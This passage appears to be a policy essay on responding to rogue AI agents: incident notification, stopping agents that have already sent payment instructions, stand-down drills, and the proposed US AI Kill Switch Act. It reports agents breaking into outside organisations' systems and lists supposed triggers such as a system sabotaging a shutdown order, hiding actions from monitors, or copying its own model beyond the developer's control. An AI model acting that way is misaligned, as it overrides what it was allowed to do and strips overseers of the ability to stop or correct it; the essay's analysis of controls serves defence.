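The practices give much less guidance on what an organisation should do when somebody else's agent gets into its systems. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* makes this objection. Its writer, the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 cases that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026. About half reached an outside party, and none of those parties was training or testing an agent at the time.

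He has a commercial interest in companies worrying about this, and the agencies did give outsiders some attention. They tell developers to set up channels for receiving reports from affected organisations, notify those organisations, and share timelines and transcripts with their responders. Ordinary guidance on intrusions still applies to the organisation whose systems an agent enters.

But notification can come very late. TechRadar says OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, while organisations typically keep their logs for 90 days. An organisation with that policy would have had six days left to save its earliest logs of the breach.

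An affected organisation also can't stop the developer's agent. It can only block the agent's access to its own systems, by revoking the passwords and access tokens the agent obtained. The agencies ask developers to revoke the credentials they control, so the affected organisation has to revoke the rest. To do that, it needs to have made an inventory of who and what has access to its systems before an incident.

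NIST plans to update its general advice on incident response and is considering a separate part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

### Why a stopped agent can still make a payment

In August 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre issued interim advice on AI agents that recommended being able to halt them immediately, including by cutting their network access and their connection to the model. The advice does not legally require anyone to build or test such a stop.

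The advice to cut off both the model and the network is sound. As with Control Room, cutting off the model doesn't end a program the agent has already started, but without the network that program can't reach anything outside.

Neither cut recalls an instruction the agent has already sent. Suppose an agent that pays a company's invoices tells the bank at 10:00 to send £40,000 to a fraudster posing as a supplier. A clerk notices and stops the agent at 10:01. The bank already has a valid instruction and will carry it out whether or not the agent is still running. If it was an instant payment, the money has probably gone. If the agent scheduled it for 5 pm, the clerk has nearly seven hours to cancel it, but she has to do so through the bank.

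A stop can also leave people unsure what has happened. Suppose the clerk cuts the network after the bank receives the instruction to pay a genuine bill but before its confirmation arrives. The agent's records will show the payment as unfinished, and a colleague may pay the bill again by hand.

So the clerk has to stop the agent, withdraw its permission to use the account, and ask the bank which instructions it has received. The TechRadar article stresses withdrawing permission because, even after the agent is stopped, another copy could use its access token a minute later if the token is still valid.

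A designed-in delay would make the stop far more useful. If the agent pays out £2,000 a minute and the clerk stops it after 15 minutes, the company has lost £30,000. If the bank holds each payment for an hour, she can still cancel them all. Genuine payments would also arrive an hour late, but that hardly matters for most invoices.

Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes testing this with a stand-down drill. Staff tell an agent to stop, then check that it has lost access to their systems and has stopped acting. They run the drill on agents working as a team, because an agent may have passed a task to another before stopping. A good drill for the payment agent would also include a call to the bank.

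### The proposed US laws

Congressman Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to use it after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

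The bill would therefore require a designed-in override and also let the government decide when to use it. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* gives the details:

- **Coverage.** The bill would cover systems whose computing power for development would cost more than $100 million, if the company offers them to outside users and earns at least $500 million a year from them.
- **Required controls.** The company must be able to refuse new requests, cut off users, reduce the system's computing power, disable single capabilities and shut the whole system down.
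- **Triggers.** The secretary could act if a system sabotaged an order to shut down, hid its actions from monitors or pursued a goal its developer never intended. Unintended conduct that caused ten deaths or $100 million in damage would also qualify.
- **Orders.** Each order would have to be in proportion to the danger. The company would carry it out itself and preserve the model and its records, and officials could check compliance through audits and inspections.

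The audits Anadolu Agency describes would follow an order, so they could reveal a broken switch only after it was needed. The bill's thresholds may also exclude a system involved in the incident that prompted it. According to Nairametrics, one of the two models in the Hugging Face break-in had not been released, so it presumably earned nothing. The bill might not cover that model unless it counts unreleased models together with the company's commercial ones.

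Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports that companies could face fines of up to $2 million a day for breaking the act's rules, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The larger fine would be severe for a company earning $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day. But a company earning $40 billion a year from one model would lose about $110 million in revenue each day the model was fully shut down, so paying the fine would cost less than obeying the order.

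The Senate also has a bill, announced in September, that proposes an "emergency button" to make AI systems easier to shut down, according to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*. Neither bill had become law by early October 2026.

California's legislature had already passed a bill with a similar requirement, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to put in place a way to shut a model down before they started training it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because it singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not people used them for anything risky.

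### Should a government be able to order a shutdown?

The best argument for such a power is that a developer doesn't bear all the harm its system causes. In the earlier example, missing a real hazard does 99 times as much harm as a needless stop, so stopping is worthwhile once the hazard is more than 1 per cent likely. If the developer would suffer only a tenth of the harm from a missed hazard but all the harm from a needless stop, it would be better off waiting until the hazard is about 9 per cent likely. An official who counts everyone's losses would stop the system much sooner, at just over 1 per cent.

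Officials' incentives are skewed too, because they don't bear the losses from a needless shutdown and may have other reasons for ordering one. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, told Reason that the power is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to solve a real emergency. A dispute over a shutdown might resemble the one over the US government's June 2026 order to Anthropic, in which the company argued that nobody had demonstrated any harm.

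Thierer also doubts that the government could act fast enough, and the cases in the previous section support his view. In September, OpenAI's staff needed two and a half hours to stop their own run after an alert reached them directly. A cabinet secretary would first have to hear about the problem, consult two colleagues and issue an order. In July, OpenAI itself noticed nothing for eight days, so the government could not have ordered it to stop during that time.

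These objections count more against giving the government power to order a shutdown than against requiring developers to be able to shut their systems down. Developers could use a required override within seconds, without waiting for an official. Thierer worries that companies subject to this requirement would meet the legal minimum and stop trying to do better. Some might, but a legal minimum would still be better than having no shutdown at all. The government's power would be most useful against a slow danger, such as a system that keeps causing harm for weeks while its developer refuses to withdraw it.

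Shutting down a widely used model also harms the people who depend on it. A hospital that uses one to sort urgent messages might have nobody free to sort them by hand at midnight. The House bill partly addresses this by allowing narrower orders and letting officials require developers to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. Moving to an earlier version works only if it lacks the same fault and the hospital's software still runs on it, so someone has to test the switch beforehand. The duty to build narrower controls may be the bill's most valuable part. Anthropic lacked such a control in June, when it had to withdraw two models from everyone.

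Shutting down a model is harder when people have downloaded it and can run it on their own computers, because an order to the developer doesn't stop those copies. Jason Rebholz, who runs the security company Evoke Security, told IT Brew that a universal switch is "near impossible to implement today" and compared it to shutting down the internet globally.

SB 1047 required developers to shut down only the copies they controlled. The House bill's thresholds have a similar effect, because they apply to companies that run a model and sell access to it. This spares developers a duty they couldn't fulfill, but it leaves no central way to shut down downloaded copies. It may also encourage customers who fear a government shutdown to choose a model they can download.

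The House bill lists an agent's unauthorised access to its own model as a reason for an emergency order, but here too, by the time officials issue one, the agent may already have a copy of the model running on a computer outside the developer's control. NIST, NSA and CISA advise operators to find and restrict the channels through which an agent could make such a copy, which they have to do before the agent starts work.
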